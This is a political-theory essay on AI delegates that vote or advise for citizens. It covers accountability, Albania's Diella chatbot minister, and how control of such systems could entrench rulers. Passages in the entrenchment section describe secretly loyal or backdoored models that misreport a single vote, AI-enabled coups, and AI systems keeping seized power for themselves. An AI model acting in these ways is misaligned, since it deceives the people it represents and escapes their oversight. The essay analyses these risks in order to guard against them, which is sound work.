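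The main disagreement is over the fourth premise. Someone who thinks power is bad only when people misuse it will be reassured that the German super-voters seldom overturned a majority. Pettit's followers would care more that members could see how their delegates voted and dismiss them immediately. On either view, AI delegates with secret votes and secret instructions would be more worrying than the Pirate Party's human delegates.

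### Parties, platforms and the freedom to switch

One objection is that power is already concentrated in democracies. Party leaders tell hundreds of legislators how to vote, a few owners control much of the press, and a few companies run the platforms where people discuss politics. Delegates might weaken some of this power. A delegate that read several newspapers for the tenant would make her less dependent on any single owner.

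This objection has considerable force for delegates that only advise, since their operators would resemble newspaper owners. It is weaker for delegates that vote, because newspaper readers still mark their own ballots, and party leaders instruct legislators whose votes are usually public and whom citizens can remove. Existing concentrations may also combine with new ones if the company that runs a platform also runs the delegates that read it. In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?*, Schneier argues that concentrated power is always a threat to democracy and that AI could either add to it or spread power more widely. He regards society's failure to regulate social media as a mistake to learn from. Existing concentrations seem a better reason to avoid repeating that mistake than to assume another concentration is harmless.

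Another objection is that the operator is perhaps more like a citizen's employee than her master, since she can cancel her subscription and a slave cannot dismiss her master. The Pirate Party's experience supports this, since Kling and colleagues think the threat of losing delegations helped restrain super-voters.

But this threat, like the threat to an operator's reputation, works only if users learn that something is wrong. The tenant's new provider must also differ from the old one in the part that caused the problem. If both use the same base model, switching brands won't protect her from its developer. She may also lose a profile built up over several years, unless the law or the provider lets her take it with her. And when a city has chosen one system for an official consultation, individual residents can't switch. The city may also be locked in to its supplier, a risk the OECD warns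 about.

Timing also weakens the threat of users leaving, because the result of a vote that caused a scandal might already be law by the time they cancel. If the provider with two million delegates then lost half its users, it could still reverse the next 51% vote by changing the votes of 10% of its remaining delegates. People who never used delegates also have to live with the results of these votes, but they have no subscription to cancel.

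Switching would be more useful if more providers had truly separate models. Schneier points to Switzerland, whose government has released a public language model developed with the university ETH Zurich. He expects such models to act as a counterweight to corporate ones, not to replace them. A public model would reduce concentration if citizens could still choose others. If a government made it the only choice, officials could influence every delegate in the country, including those of citizens who wanted to vote them out.

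## What happens to democratic accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. When the actor is a government, removing it is the last step, after it has explained what it did and the forum has questioned and judged the explanation.

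A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a newspaper or the electorate. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise an official who reports to the public is just giving out information. In a parliamentary democracy, voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants. Each group in this chain must explain its conduct to the group that gave it power. AI delegates would add a link at the voters' end, where citizens now speak for themselves.

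People also use "accountable" to mean transparent or responsive. Suppose the tenant's city council adopts the housing bill after consulting residents' delegates. If the council publishes the system's code and instructions, it is being transparent, which helps, but nobody is required to examine them or answer for them. If it amends the bill whenever the delegates' views shift, it is being responsive, but this happens before the decision, and accountability concerns decisions already made.

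Even an accurate system needs to be accountable. Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali's *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) describes an experiment called Generative Social Choice, in which GPT-4 helped write statements to represent a group's opinions. 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. That is a good score, but the other 16% would still need to know whom they could ask for an explanation.

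### Who holds the record

Suppose a council announces that 56% of residents' AI delegates supported a housing bill. A tenant may be able to look up her own delegate's vote, but only the system's operator has everyone's profiles and the instructions that turned them into votes. If it updates the profiles every night and keeps no copies, not even the operator could later reconstruct the profiles used in the vote.

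An opponent could commission a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents. If 480 supported the bill, the margin of error would be about three points either way, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between the poll and the delegates' result. The council could still reply that the poll caught people off guard, whereas the delegates reflected their considered views. Residents would be judging the council on evidence about their own views that only the council's supplier could check.

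### Reasons that nobody can inspect

A forum needs more than figures because it also has to test whether the actor's reasons were good. A councillor can say why she voted for six storeys, and a journalist can compare her answer with her earlier speeches and her donors. An AI delegate can also give an explanation, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the vote.

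The philosopher John Danaher made this opacity central to *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He argues that a legitimate public decision needs a procedure that people can take part in and understand. A government that relied on an algorithm people couldn't follow would therefore lose some of its legitimacy, even if the algorithm made better decisions than people do. Danaher considers resisting such systems, which means giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for instance by having humans review the output. He is pessimistic about both, since reviewers who can't follow a system may approve whatever it produces.

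Danaher's worry is about algorithms that rule people. A defender of delegates could reply that a delegate only passes on what its owner thinks, which is fair when the owner can recognise the view as hers. The reply fails on building heights, because the tenant has never considered them. If her delegate votes on them anyway, she is in much the same position as someone whose benefits an algorithm has cut, except that officials will describe the decision as her own.

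Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari make a more specific argument about officials and judges who apply the law in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy*. On the theory of legitimacy they use, an official decision must serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on reasons that fit those aims, and the public must have access to those reasons, a condition they call publicity. They argue that machine learning decisions don't meet these requirements, because statistical operations that people can't inspect determine the result. They don't condemn every use. Much depends on how far the software replaces decisions that used to rest on accessible reasons, and on whether the surrounding institutions still require someone to give reasons.

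Voters do not have to give public reasons for their votes. A tenant may vote against a bill because she dislikes the mayor, and the secret ballot protects her from having to admit it. The principle that officials should justify their decisions publicly therefore gives no ground for objecting to an AI delegate's vote merely because its reasons are obscure. The problem arises when the council relies on those votes to justify a decision. Residents can dispute a councillor's claim that the city is short of homes, even if he adds that most delegates agreed. But they have no argument to dispute if his only reason is that the delegates were in favour and nobody can explain why.

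### Dividing the blame

Suppose the bill passes and a builder demolishes the tenant's block. The councillor could truthfully say that he followed the residents' delegates, the operator that the delegates followed the residents' profiles, and the developer that it only supplied a general-purpose model. All three could add, also truthfully, that the residents, including the tenant, agreed to the settings.

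Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways of dealing with it in large organisations, including the following three. A court can treat the whole organisation as one actor, which would let it fine the operator without identifying the engineer at fault, but the operator didn't decide to allow the demolition. A forum can also pick any member to answer for the group, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair, and which here could make the tenant responsible for losing her own home. Or it can blame each person in proportion to what they did, which is the fairest method but requires a record of who did what, and the operator may have the only copy.

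The remaining method is to hold the person at the top responsible, as parliaments do with ministers. It seems the most promising for delegates, since voters can use it without understanding the software. But it works only if the person at the top could have decided otherwise. Councillors who are free to reject the delegates' vote are still responsible if they follow it, but residents can't reasonably punish them for the result if the law obliges them to follow it.

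Forums also depend on people inside organisations who refuse orders or disclose them. A clerk told to record opponents' votes as abstentions might tell a newspaper. Software would normally carry out the same instruction without reporting it, so a council that replaced its clerks with software would also remove some potential witnesses.

### A government that grades itself

A government might publish a monthly satisfaction score, compiled from what citizens' AI delegates report, and invite the public to judge it by that score. If the government controls the system, a high score may not show that it is doing well, because the delegates also brief citizens on what the government has been doing and so influence how satisfied citizens are.

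Let $q$ be the percentage of citizens who would be satisfied on the government's record alone, $k$ the percentage points that the briefings add, and $d$ the points added by false reporting. The published score is then

$$R=q+k+d$$

while an honest survey by someone else would find $q+k$. Four governments could all publish a score of 58:

| Government | Satisfied on its record alone | Added by influence | Added by misreporting | Published score | Independent survey |
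|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record, honest system | 58 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Poor record, false score | 40 | 0 | 18 | 58 | 40 |
| Poor record, slanted briefings | 40 | 18 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Poor record, some of each | 40 | 10 | 8 | 58 | 50 |

The government in the second row is lying, and a survey would expose the lie. A survey couldn't distinguish the third row from the first, because 58% of citizens really are satisfied in both. A government that controls the score can falsify it, but the judgement becomes circular only when the government also controls something that changes citizens' minds. If an independent company wrote the briefings, they might well mislead people, but the government wouldn't be shaping the public's judgement of its own performance.

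Governments have always done this, with speeches, flattering statistics and sometimes a state broadcaster. The difference with AI is one of degree, though opponents can answer a speech more easily than a private briefing.

Experience also limits how large $k$ can be. A tenant whose rent has doubled won't easily believe that housing is going well, and evidence on persuasion suggests that people's views are easier to change on unfamiliar questions. The circular effect would therefore be strongest on matters that citizens can't observe for themselves, such as public debt or the award of contracts. Optimising the briefings for a higher score could have the same effect without anyone planning it.

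### Whether an election breaks the circle

An election with its own officials and its own count removes $d$, because the government can't misreport ballots it never handles. But $k$ remains if voters get their advice from the same system.

Suppose a share $s$ of voters would support the government on its record, a share $u$ of all voters use the system, and users hold the same range of opinions as everyone else. If the system wins over a fraction $p$ of the opponents who use it, and nobody moves the other way, the government gets a majority when

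$$p>\frac{\tfrac12-s}{u\,(1-s)}$$

The table gives the share of those opponents that it would have to win over.

| Support on the record alone | If 20% of voters use the system | If 60% of voters use it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 28% |
| 45% | 45% | 15% |
| 49% | 10% | 3% |

An independent election is thus a strong check on a clearly unpopular government, even if many voters take the government's advice, but a weak check on one that would otherwise narrowly lose. We can't tell from the persuasion experiments how realistic these percentages are, because the experiments measured shifts in support, not switched votes. Some voters would also distrust advice from anything the government runs, which would make it harder for the government to swing a close election.

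A citizen who receives advice from an AI system still marks her own ballot. If AI delegates cast the votes, misreporting becomes possible again, and the election no longer provides an independent check. Even if observers from every party counted the votes perfectly, they could be counting votes that the government's system had produced.

### When there is nobody to question

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman considers votes in which citizens make law directly. In many countries, a group that collects enough signatures can put a proposal to a popular vote. Altman sees such initiatives as potential safety valves for discontent. AI makes them cheaper and could make them more frequent, because it can draft the law, help find people who will sign, and tailor arguments to each voter.

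Altman imagines a campaign in 2029 in which backers with hidden funding use AI to write a proposal for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants. The AI runs the signature drive in days, then fills online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who support the proposal. It passes with 58% of the vote and sets off a constitutional crisis. Altman calls this a future of automated plebiscites. He prefers what he calls augmented deliberation, in which AI supports public debate under safeguards that include independent audits.

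In a plebiscite, the public is both the actor that must answer for the decision and the forum that judges it. If the law turns out badly, voters can't dismiss themselves, and its sponsors may hold no office from which they could be removed. The government that must carry out the law can truthfully say that it didn't choose it. AI delegates would extend this problem to far more laws, since they could vote on hundreds of proposals a year that their owners never read.

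But initiatives can also make officials more accountable. A referendum to repeal an existing law lets citizens overrule their representatives without waiting for an election, and cheaper drafting would help a tenants' union as well as a billionaire. Altman's real examples are also less convincing than his imagined one. He traces recent electoral shocks to AI interference and finds similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit vote, which took place years before today's generative AI. The 2029 story helps show what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

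### What citizens should keep for themselves

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Should We Automate Democracy?* and opposes letting software take over citizens' part in politics. The case against doing so is that it treats democracy as only a way of collecting preferences, which would make collecting more of them, more often, an improvement. Citizens also have to argue with one another and live with the people they outvote. He doesn't reject every use of AI. Lazar and Manuali mention his suggestion that it could pick out novel or detailed submissions to a public consultation, presumably for an official to read.

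Lazar and Manuali identify four uses of language models: summarising what people wrote, combining it into shared statements, representing individuals by predicting their preferences, and helping a discussion along. They conclude that the models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. Some parts of the process are valuable in themselves, so having a machine perform them for people defeats the purpose. People with opposed interests also need a fair procedure that they can see working. A tenant who loses a vote by 52 to 48 may hate the result, but she can understand how she lost. She has no count to check if a mediator reports that the group has reached a consensus she doesn't share.

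The argument about visible procedures seems stronger against mediators than against delegates. A city could count delegates' votes in public as simply as it counts ballots, even though it couldn't explain how each delegate reached its decision. The argument about participation is the better one against delegates, and its strength depends on what citizens would have done without them.

Lazar and Manuali are much more hopeful about language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account. Hidalgo's unofficial estimates of support for each bill could help people do both. If a legislator voted against a bill that 70% of her constituents appeared to support, she would be asked for evidence if she claimed that a silent majority was behind her. A delegate could also help its owner question officials by reading council minutes the owner has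 no time for, comparing a councillor's promises with his votes, or drafting a request for documents.

This is a good answer to the charge that delegates must weaken accountability, because it gives the forum more information and better questions. But it works only if the official under scrutiny doesn't control the system, since she would otherwise be judged against her own figures. The estimate also mustn't bind her, because a legislator who can't reject it may simply point to the number instead of defending her decision. A city could therefore make its councillors less accountable by giving legal force to the same estimate that had previously helped hold them to account.

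### Diella, Albania's "AI minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Diella had been working since January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had logged 972,000 interactions, according to a government description reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE. A year after the announcement, Diella's role in procurement was still in development.

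Diella shows what happens to responsibility when a government puts software where the public expects a minister. It can't show whether delegates misreport or change what people want, because it doesn't model citizens' political preferences, or speak or vote for anyone.

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, citing El País, reports that Rama said he was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, and that tenders would be completely free of corruption. A speech attributed to Diella, shown on a screen in parliament, claimed that it had no relatives to favour and that its loyalty was mathematical. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability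 as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement for calling someone to account. The opposition had asked about the mechanism, but the speech claimed something like the virtue.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to overturn Diella's appointment, and the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court called the case unprecedented. The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* explains that the disputed presidential decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. The court found that Diella is a software platform with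 no legal personality and isn't a member of the cabinet. Responsibility for anything the state does with AI stays with the body or official that holds the legal power to do it, and neither can use the technology as an excuse.

Legally, Rama answers for the system, and whoever has legal authority over a tender answers for that tender. This is the hierarchical solution to the problem of many hands, and it is clearer than the situation ABC Color described in September, when no named person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. But no one has yet had to apply this principle to a contract that went wrong.

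The court said in general terms who is responsible, but it did not decide whether the prime minister could call a chatbot a minister. It held that the decrees laid down no general rule it could review, and that the opposition members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

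Meanwhile, a court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest in December 2025. Prosecutors accuse both of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. They suspect the pair of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, while others in the group allegedly intimidated competitors into withdrawing their appeals. Investigators have seized assets worth €40 million from Karçanaj and four other suspects.

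Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that by 3 November 2026 the High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. The investigation continues. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that no court had convicted the people involved and that the suspect tenders didn't include Diella's development. EFE found no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

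These accusations show why Diella's lack of relatives is beside the point, since the people who maintain the software can take bribes even if it can't. They don't show that Diella is corrupt. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether its makers could have tuned it to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026).

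Albania's court had a fairly easy task in one respect, because Diella does not represent citizens. If a contract goes wrong, Rama can try to blame the software or the agency, but the court has already ruled out blaming the software. A minister who had relied on citizens' AI delegates could say that the public had chosen the contractor.

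## How control could become permanent

Misreporting, preference shaping and agenda control become catastrophic when citizens can no longer remove the people who control the system. As long as citizens have that power, a minister who blames their AI delegates for a bad contract can lose the next election. A rigged vote on housing does harm, but a later council can repeal the bill unless whoever rigged the vote also decides who sits on that council.

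Concentrated control doesn't automatically lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

### The argument for entrenchment

The argument that control of AI delegates could help rulers to make themselves irremovable has five premises:

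1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse.
2. AI can do enough of their work that refusals would no longer stop a ruler.
3. A system that models citizens' political views shows a ruler who is likely to resist.
4. Whoever controls that system can claim that the public consents.
5. Elections, courts, armies and foreign governments all fail to remove the ruler.

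The first premise has good historical support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that states have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and cites the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this reliance helped make governments more responsive. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders. Near the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). But the regime lasted four decades, so people's ability to withdraw their cooperation doesn't mean they soon will.

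The second premise is plausible for surveillance and much more speculative for armies. Page imagines a state assigning an AI agent to watch each citizen. If a model could review everything one person wrote and said for $10 a year, covering East Germany's 16 million people would cost $160 million a year, while paying 90,000 officers $20,000 each would cost $1.8 billion. These prices are illustrative, and the state would still have to record the conversations and arrest people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will want to replace human operators with faster and potentially cheaper systems, and asks whether such systems could allow disobedience. For now, every large army and civil service depends on many people.

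There is partial evidence for the third premise. In the Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero helped run, models predicted people's policy choices much better than chance. Page cites a study which found that local unrest in China increased government purchases of facial-recognition technology, so officials evidently expect such tools to be useful. However, predicting that someone dislikes a government is easier than predicting that she will join a strike against it. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million citizens would join, and a model flags 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 575,000 people, of whom only 14% would have joined. A court that wants proof could not use this result, but a government willing to question or intimidate half a million people might find it accurate enough.

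Governments have long rigged elections and then claimed the results as proof of consent. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. A government that controlled citizens' AI delegates could claim consent every day, on any question. It could even tell a protester that her own delegate had supported the policy. She would know that she didn't support it, but she might still believe that her neighbours did.

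The fifth premise is mostly conjecture. The two best-known accounts of how it might come true disagree about whether anyone has to plan it.

### Seizing power deliberately

A coup is hard to carry out because it needs many people's help. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration*, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to describe coups as coordination problems, in which each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this difficulty by doing the work of the people plotters now have to persuade.

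They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey him instead of the law. Somebody with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to a person or group, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help them. Or a few people in a leading company or government could have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to the models they help to build, and that companies already use some models they haven't released.

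A plot is less likely to be stopped by a refusal if obedient AI systems replace some of the people it needs. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, one refusal would stop it, and each commander is 80% likely to comply, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If AI systems that always obey replaced 15 of them, the chance would be $0.8^{5}$, or about 33%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a plot that looks likely to win may suddenly get everyone's help. Whether it looks that way in the first few hours is therefore very important.

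Control of AI delegates would be most useful in those hours, because delegates can make it look as though the public has already accepted the new government. Suppose a president loses an election, claims fraud, and announces within an hour that the delegates of 58% of citizens support extending his term. Officers deciding whether to obey him have no quick way to check. The delegates could also tell their owners that most people accept the extension, so there is little point in protesting. If delegates cast binding votes, their controller might not need to announce a false result, because the delegates could vote for the extension themselves. A model with a hidden objective could represent its owners faithfully for years and misreport only that vote, so earlier audits would have found nothing wrong.

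Critics have found several weak points in this account. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, but notes that elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. AI may not become capable enough, or competitors may catch up before anyone can exploit a lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that automating state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power, but that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

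Plotters also have reason to distrust their AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with that power, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. Systems with aims of their own might then keep the power for themselves. This risk could deter a cautious plotter, but it would do little to protect citizens from a reckless one, because they would lose their power whether he or the AI systems ended up with it.

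### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody plans. They write that people keep institutions working for them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because governments and companies can't function without people's labour and judgement. The implicit influence may matter more, they argue, although it is hard to notice because it has never been absent.

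Tax is the clearest case. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work, and a general strike halves the amount of work done. The government loses 40% of its revenue. If AI produced most of the country's income and taxes on people's work supplied only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government 5% of its revenue, and it could probably wait for the strikers to give up.

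Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, so the comparison only partly supports the argument. Building a democracy on oil money may be much harder than keeping an existing one, and AI revenue would arrive in both democratic and undemocratic countries.

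In this account, democracy can weaken without any official wanting it to. Each ministry automates because machines are cheaper, or because a rival country has already done so. Politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to word them, and eventually elections still take place but have little effect on what the state does. Companies use their growing wealth to influence policy, which makes them wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

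AI delegates could let a tenant who once voted every four years state her view on every bill. This would strengthen her explicit influence just as her implicit influence weakens, but it would give the government no new reason to do what she wants. Delegates could also take over some of the human work in politics. A party needs volunteers to knock on doors and members to pay its bills, so it has to keep them reasonably happy. If it could win by persuading delegates, it could do without the volunteers. And if legislators and voters' delegates relied on the same base model, the two might agree simply because they shared that model.

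In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect a technology to do, often before it happens. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. Workers who expected to lose their leverage could strike while they still had it, and voters could elect a party that promised to keep people in government jobs.

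Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but opposition could fail. Governments have often answered unrest with emergency powers, so conflict might speed up the loss of influence as easily as stop it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of his objection when they argue that if people tried to use the state to protect their jobs, companies would lobby it too. His criticism is strongest against the claim that the outcome is irreversible, because that would require opposition to fail every time. Whether AI helps or replaces human overseers may matter more than how quickly it spreads. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could strengthen institutions if it mainly helps the people overseeing them.

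Later accounts tend to combine the two routes. 80,000 Hours treats power grabs, concentrated wealth and interference with what people know as dangers that reinforce one another, and reports that experts disagree about which matters most. Introducing an interview with Hadshar, Qureshi describes Hadshar's view that extreme concentration of power could come about without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, and her fear that elections might stop mattering.

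### The secret ballot

Secret ballots make it mostly pointless to bribe or threaten voters, because voters can't prove how they voted. An AI delegate that casts a person's vote keeps a record that could serve as proof, unless its designers prevent this. Even a delegate that only advises her keeps a profile that someone could use to predict her vote.

Even a fallible prediction is enough for a threat to work. Suppose a landlord who wants a zoning bill to pass gets hold of the delegates' predictions for 100 tenants, of whom 60 support the bill and 40 oppose it. If the predictions are right 80% of the time for both groups, they label 32 opponents and 12 supporters as opponents. He refuses to renew the leases of all 44, which costs each of them €5,000. An opponent's expected loss is €4,000 and a supporter's is €1,000, so it pays to look like a supporter. In general, if $a$ is the share of opponents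 that the model identifies correctly, $b$ the share of supporters, and $L$ the cost of the punishment, the pressure on an opponent is

$$L(a+b-1)$$

The pressure disappears only when the model does no better than guessing. The 12 supporters lose their homes by mistake, but the landlord may not care.

The same list would help someone buy votes without wasting money on people who already agreed with him. If delegates cast the votes, he could check the voting record before paying. A government could use the predictions to decide whose benefits to review without having to say why, and the people it chose would find it hard to prove why they were chosen.

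Refusing to have a delegate offers only limited protection. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that seemingly harmless details, such as following a band or using certain slang, can reveal private traits. In a country where most people had delegates, refusing one might also look suspicious.

As long as people mark their own ballots in private, pressure based on predictions mainly affects what they say and do before the vote. The tenant can still vote against the bill, but she has to make sure her delegate predicts that she will support it.

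### Teaching the delegate false views

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his definition, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses to convey one that differs from her private preference.

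Suppose 60% of citizens privately oppose a government, and half of them tell their delegates that they support it. The delegates report 70% support. An auditor who compared the delegates' votes with what their owners had told them would find no misreporting, but the delegates would be casting the votes of 30% of citizens for policies those citizens opposed. The delegates would also misjudge these citizens' views on unrelated questions, such as schools and taxes, because they would infer those views from the false statements of support.

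Some of these citizens might eventually believe what they had said, as people did in the Swedish choice-blindness experiments. But those participants didn't know anyone had switched their answers, so people who lie deliberately may be less likely to change their minds.

Falsification also keeps opponents from knowing how many others agree with them. Suppose ten neighbours all want to get rid of the mayor. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second neighbour suspects that her delegate informs on her and decides to wait until two people have spoken, the first neighbour speaks, nobody follows, and the mayor looks popular. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone,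 including many participants.

This weakens the argument for entrenchment in one respect, because a ruler whom everyone fears also gets false reports. The more the government punishes people for what they tell their delegates, the less they will tell them. East Germany's leaders watched their citizens closely and still fell quickly. But a ruler with AI might not have to rely on what people tell their delegates. A model that can infer someone's politics from her slang may detect a lie that fools her neighbours. The government could then publish the 70% figure and privately use a more accurate one. It would know what citizens really thought while they remained mistaken about one another, which is the most dangerous combination. It is unclear how well a model could detect deliberate falsification, since people who knew how it worked would start to disguise their slang too.

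### Who would resist

Even a well-informed ruler would face judges, generals, regional governments and other countries. The LessWrong post argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through public belief in legitimate procedures, veto power spread across many offices, and professional norms. It adds that each works only because a plotter needs many people to cooperate. A court can declare an extended term illegal, but it needs officials who will obey the ruling. A general's refusal matters less if the drones obey someone else. These objections are therefore strong while people do most of the state's work, and they weaken as the second premise becomes true.

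Federalism also makes a takeover harder, because a plotter who captured the capital would still have to deal with regional governments that ran their own elections and police. But those governments may all buy AI from the same firms, and fifty delegate systems built on three models would provide fewer independent checks than fifty police forces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs.

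Foreign governments can impose sanctions or shelter exiles, though many dictatorships have survived both. Rivalry can also have the opposite effect, since fear of falling behind is one reason Kulveit and colleagues give for states to automate. 80,000 Hours thinks an AI-powered regime could outlast earlier ones because strikes would no longer hurt it and AI could preserve a dictator's aims after his death. It adds that a single world power would have no foreign rivals. These arguments concern technology that doesn't exist yet. No regime has ever been permanent, so history gives no direct support for the most extreme version of the claim, but a regime that lasted 40 years would be effectively permanent for most of the people living under it.

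A more optimistic reply is that AI delegates could help citizens against their rulers. Page describes a Brazilian project launched in 2016, Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Delegates could also solve the ten neighbours' problem. Each neighbour could privately tell her delegate that she would speak out if at least five others did, and the delegates could keep the names secret until they had six. All ten would then agree to speak out without anyone having to go first.

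This could work very well, but only if the mayor had no access to the delegates before the sixth neighbour agreed. If he did, the pledges would give him a list of his opponents and what it would take for each of them to act. In Page's account, the hopeful scenario depends on agents that serve each individual's interests and on companies having little central influence over what those agents say. The optimistic reply is therefore a good reason to want independently controlled delegates, but it doesn't answer an argument about delegates under concentrated control.

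### Signs of entrenchment

Incumbents in healthy democracies have advantages. Voters know their names, journalists report what they do, and incumbents can time popular spending to fall before an election. These advantages make a government harder to remove, but voters can still do it, so the useful signs that control is becoming permanent are changes that would protect a government even if most people wanted it gone.

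*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds recurring features that further authoritarian control, including excessive reliance on automation, the merging of large amounts of data, gaps in oversight, and close links between administrative and military systems. These features aren't closely tied to regime type and don't necessarily require advanced AI, so a democracy could develop several of them without noticing. The study sets no threshold for how many would amount to entrenchment. The contrasts below are a reasonable way to apply its findings to delegates, but they are not an established test.

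| Where to look | Ordinary incumbency | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular governments | They often lose, and leave | They stay, however unpopular they become |
| Rules of the delegate system | Changes need wide agreement | The governing party changes them before votes it might lose |
| Delegates' reports compared with anonymous surveys | Gaps go in both directions | Gaps grow, and favour the government |
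| Giving up a delegate | It costs a citizen some convenience | It costs her benefits, permits or a job |
| Delegates' profiles | Police and welfare offices can't see them | Officials combine them with other records |
| Courts and auditors | They sometimes overrule the operator, which complies | They keep meeting but never change anything |

Frightened people may lie to pollsters too, which can make the comparison with surveys misleading. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They give half of a random sample four harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. The other half get the same four plus "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of people support the government, and no individual has revealed her answer. If a delegate system reported 70% support in the same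 week, a great deal of opposition would be hidden, whether because the system misreported people's views or because people were afraid to share them.

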